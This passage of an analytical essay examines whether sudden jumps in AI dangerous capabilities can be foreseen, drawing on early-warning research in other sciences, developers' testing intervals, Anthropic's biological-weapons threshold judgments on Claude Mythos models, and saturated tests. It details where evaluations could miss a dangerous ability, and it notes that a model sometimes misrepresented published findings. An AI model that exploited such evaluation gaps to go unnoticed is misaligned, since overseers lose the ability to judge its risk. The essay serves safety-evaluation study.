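If each new model uses four times as much compute as the last, one model could fail all 100 trials of a test and the next could succeed more than 10% of the time, even with the widest rise in the table. With 10,000 trials, the lead is more than a fourfold increase in compute in every row. For a developer, running more trials may therefore matter more than finding out whether the change is a crossover or a transition.

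The calculation assumes that the curve keeps the same shape at very low success rates. That assumption may not hold if larger models solve the task in a new way. The trials also have to cover the danger in question, since 10,000 attempts at one problem provide little evidence about other problems.

A success rate too low for a test to detect can still be dangerous. At a rate of 0.03%, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, which they can use if they can recognize it. The danger is greatest for tasks such as finding a flaw in software, where checking an answer can be quick and cheap. In biology, checking a design may take weeks in a laboratory, which limits attackers but also makes large tests impractical for developers.

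### What other sciences learned about slowing as an alarm

Ecologists, climate scientists and doctors have already tried to use slowing as a warning sign. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues proposed that systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the human brain might show the same signs before an abrupt change. Researchers can rarely disturb such systems and time their recovery, so they usually study natural fluctuations.

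If a quantity returns to its resting value at rate κ while random shocks of strength *s* disturb it, its variance is s²/(2κ), and the correlation between two values separated by a time Δ is exp(−κΔ). Both should rise as κ falls toward zero near a tipping point. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, all of which showed signs of slowing beforehand. Liu and colleagues describe laboratory populations of yeast whose fluctuations revealed an approaching collapse.

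Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, pointed out that stronger shocks also raise the variance, so a warning should require both the variance and the correlation to rise. They looked for this joint rise in Greenland ice cores, which record abrupt warmings during the last ice age, and did not find it. They concluded that random noise had probably pushed the climate from one state to another. Like a first-order jump, such a change is hard to predict because the old state stays stable until the system leaves it.

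Boettiger and Hastings (2012) raised a different problem in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*. They simulated populations that could collapse by chance under constant conditions. When they selected only the populations that had collapsed, the records often seemed to contain warning signals. Before a chance collapse, a population has to drift toward the point of no return, and this drift can look like slowing. Historical records have the same bias, since researchers usually study them because something collapsed.

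Research on neural networks has the same bias when it covers only runs that eventually jumped. Howe's blocked runs avoid it.

Slowing can also come before harmless changes. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (2013), Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues analysed models approaching various kinds of change. They found slowing whenever a system became more sensitive to disturbances, whether or not a catastrophe followed. Slowing in a language model might therefore mean that some skill is about to improve, but it would not show which skill or whether it is dangerous.

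Results in medicine have been mixed. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) examined brain recordings of 105 seizures from 28 people with epilepsy and found no evidence of critical slowing down beforehand (*No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*). Maturana, Meisel and colleagues (2020) did find signs of it in much longer recordings from 14 patients (*Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*). These signs rose and fell in cycles, so they were better for identifying periods of higher risk than the moment a seizure would start.

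In the laser experiment by Marconi and colleagues, whether a warning appeared depended on the measurement, even though physicists understand lasers well. Disturbances lasting one microsecond produced no warning below the laser's threshold. Disturbances lasting 2.5 microseconds did produce a response below the threshold, and it was slowest at 98% of the threshold power. When the power rose steadily at three speeds, each twice the last, theory predicted the slowest response at 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4% past the threshold, and the measurements partly agreed. A developer who scales up quickly might likewise see the slowing too late for it to serve as a warning.

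Even a fairly good alarm may give mostly false warnings. Suppose a developer monitors 50 abilities, one of which is about to jump. An alarm that detects 90% of jumps and goes off for 10% of the other abilities would produce, on average, about five false warnings and 0.9 correct ones. That many false warnings may be acceptable if a warning only leads to more tests, but probably not if it stops a training run.

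### When developers test

The first safety frameworks tied tests to training compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. It also aimed for a sixfold safety margin below each danger threshold. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

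Whether such an interval is short enough depends on the transition width. If a score rises from 10% to 90% over an 81-fold range of compute, testing at every fourfold increase in compute puts about three tests within the rise. If the rise takes only a 1.3-fold increase, the tests have about an 81% chance of missing it. A sixfold margin has a similar weakness, because developers can tell that a model is sixfold below a threshold only if they can extrapolate the curve.

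Later frameworks rely more on judgment. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers every new frontier model the company plans to release, as well as updates that are much more capable than expected. Certain scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, and experts can then investigate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model could reach a critical level between two rounds of tests. The company can test more often or lower these thresholds if progress speeds up, which helps if it notices the change before a dangerous model arrives.

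The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.0, from February 2026, presented its table of thresholds and safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because the total risk depends on what every developer does. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in force since July 2026, includes regular risk reports and external review.

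Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, describes how the company generally tests several snapshots during training and then judges the release candidate, taking into account the trend leading up to it. Testing snapshots helps catch a jump during training because it shortens the interval between tests. Relying on the trend helps only if progress is fairly smooth.

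The choice of snapshot can matter too. Anthropic's expert testers generally used an earlier snapshot without safety training, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The company calls this snapshot representative. That is reasonable if abilities improve gradually, but tests on an earlier snapshot would miss an ability that appeared later in the training run. Anthropic did run its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final model.

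In its discussion of misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than weaker models, although it had concluded that neither reached the threshold for novel weapons. This precaution offers some protection even if the threshold is closer than the tests suggest, and it doesn't depend on knowing whether capabilities grow smoothly or suddenly.

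### The biology judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached CB-1.

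One of the automated CB-2 tests for Mythos 5.1 involved predicting how well RNA sequences would perform and designing better ones. Anthropic ran eight attempts per model and compared them with the results of 57 skilled people. One attempt by Mythos 5.1 beat both the best human at prediction and the best attempts by earlier models. One such result in eight means the true rate of such results could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 53%. But Anthropic's benchmarks for this test use the average score, which is poor at detecting rare but exceptional successes.

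*Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably did not reach CB-2 but criticizes the evidence. It estimates that the human participants had resources costing two to ten times as much as the model's, so a larger budget might have raised the model's score. It adds that the judgment relied heavily on expert opinion, possibly from fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the biological risk.

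Anthropic based its CB-2 judgment on four weaknesses of Mythos 5.1. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and made plans and estimates with the wrong level of detail or confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several of these weaknesses.

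If a weapons project needs all four skills, a single pass-or-fail score for the whole project could hide gradual progress, just as all-or-nothing scoring does in arithmetic. Scoring each skill separately would give more warning.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often made subtle errors of judgment.

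Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement crossed the threshold, but he wants Anthropic to explain what higher result would have crossed it. He expects that someone will eventually overcome the ways these models fail, but he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

This doubt seems justified, since a series of modest improvements is compatible with every answer in the first table. It could be the early part of a crossover or the period before the jump in a first-order transition. The estimate of working days nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, so the two measures also suggest different distances from the threshold. Without a stated rule for combining them, outsiders can't tell how much margin is left.

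### Tests with no room at the top

Developers can also lose warning when their tests are too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, describes this problem in tests of whether models could automate research. Models had reached the top of most of these tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. By September, the company had stopped running many of the automated tests on new models.

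METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had similar trouble in June, when it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The results were consistent with progress roughly on the existing trend, but a test that can't give an upper limit could also miss a jump. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

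One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research concerns the speed of the company's own AI progress, which could rise smoothly. In its September assessment, Anthropic looked for a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI and did not find one. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by METR of about 1.9-fold, possibly as high as threefold, and disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. With that much uncertainty, a company could cross the threshold without noticing, even without a sudden jump in speed. Anthropic also acknowledges that its indicators lag behind events, so it would have trouble measuring a very recent acceleration.

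### Forecasts can fail without a jump

A forecaster who knows that a score will rise smoothly can still be badly wrong about when it will rise. Suppose models take ten months to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark, following a logistic curve. A forecaster who expects the same curve seven months later will predict a score of about 30% for the date when models reach 90%.

A developer can also track progress with a measure that combines many benchmarks and so depends less on any single one. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI.

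Epoch's index can stay steady even when scores on one benchmark jump. Epoch estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope *a* for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of a(C − D). If scores on one benchmark jump from near zero to near 100% between two similar models, the calculation can give that benchmark a steep slope and leave the models' estimated capabilities almost unchanged. So a new dangerous ability could appear without a visible jump in the index, especially if no benchmark in the index measures that ability.

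Anthropic uses its own version of this index, with a different set of results, to judge whether progress is speeding up. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored well above the earlier trend. Anthropic concluded that this was a single upward shift and not a change in the rate of progress, but it could tell the two apart only after several more models had followed. The shift doesn't show that a phase transition occurred, since a better training method or a larger gap between models could have caused it.

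The index can also rank models differently from a specific test. On Anthropic's index, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Opus 5 scored 160.7, with error ranges that largely overlap. But Opus 5 did slightly better on CoBench, which tests whether models can find the causes of real engineering problems at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives earlier CoBench scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. For that risk, CoBench scores are more useful than the index, although three models are too few to show how steeply scores will rise.
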